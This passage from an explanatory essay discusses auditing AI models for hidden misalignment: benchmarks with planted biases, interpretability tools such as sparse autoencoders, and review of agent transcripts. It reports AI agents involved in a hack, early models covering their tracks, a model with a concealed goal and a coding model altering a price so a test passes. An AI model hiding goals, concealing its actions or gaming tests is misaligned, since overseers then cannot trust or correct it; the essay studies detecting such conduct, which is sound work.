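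Two benchmarks from October 2026 show mixed results for current methods. *How to train your model organism* planted biases in models that answer clinical questions. Three tools for looking inside the models helped auditors find racial biases, but one of them made age biases harder to find. Audits by conversation succeeded mostly when the model tended to mention its bias. *AM-Bench* placed unmodified models in 35 realistic workplace scenarios and found misaligned behavior in almost every model family tested. Its designers knew what would count as misbehavior in each scenario, so it measures how often known failures occur but can't show how many unknown ones remain.

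OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. This resembles the division between scanners and expert auditors in security. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to place outside researchers at OpenAI for six weeks to judge how well the company's tests capture deception and reward hacking.

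Reading the records is another bottleneck. After OpenAI's agents were involved in a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the research group METR investigated about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and was still unsure whether the AI had described the agents' conduct correctly.

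### Listing every feature inside a model

Some researchers hope to avoid searching through a model's behavior at all. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to particular subjects or ideas. Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that being able to list every feature might help show that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, an approach known as enumerative safety.

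If misaligned behavior resembles a logic flaw, even a complete and accurate list of a model's features would not be enough to find it. An auditor would still need a standard for judging which features are wrong. A feature for deception does not prove a fault, because a harmless model needs one to follow a spy novel or warn a user about a scam. The danger may also lie in a combination, as it did at Euler. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. This objection is an inference from the comparison with software.

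They are still far from perfect. In the replication of the concealed-goal model, one feature became active when the model added needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. An auditor working through a list of features would probably have labelled it "technical content" and moved on to the next one.

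The same feature also supports the best reply to the objection. It connected decimals with films and voting, which nothing in the model's answers did, and it was also active on the documents that described the biases. If a model represents its own hidden goal, an auditor with internal access may be able to read the goal directly instead of inferring it from behavior. Similarly, Anthropic has reported that features associated with concealment and manipulation were active when early versions of Claude Mythos covered their tracks. Ordinary software offers no such evidence, because the invoice page has no internal representation of a goal to leak invoices.

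It is unclear how much inspecting a model's internals helps in practice. For one group of AuditBench models, whose hidden behavior was skepticism about AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two tools that only sampled the model's text reached 15. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that the planted behaviors may be unusually easy to detect from the internals, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces.

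Access to a model's internals should help most when the model represents its behavior as something to hide. The coding model that changed $120 to $220 may have had nothing to hide because it treated a passing test as the goal. In that case, even an auditor who could read every feature would recognize the change as a sincere misunderstanding of the task only if they knew what the shop wanted.
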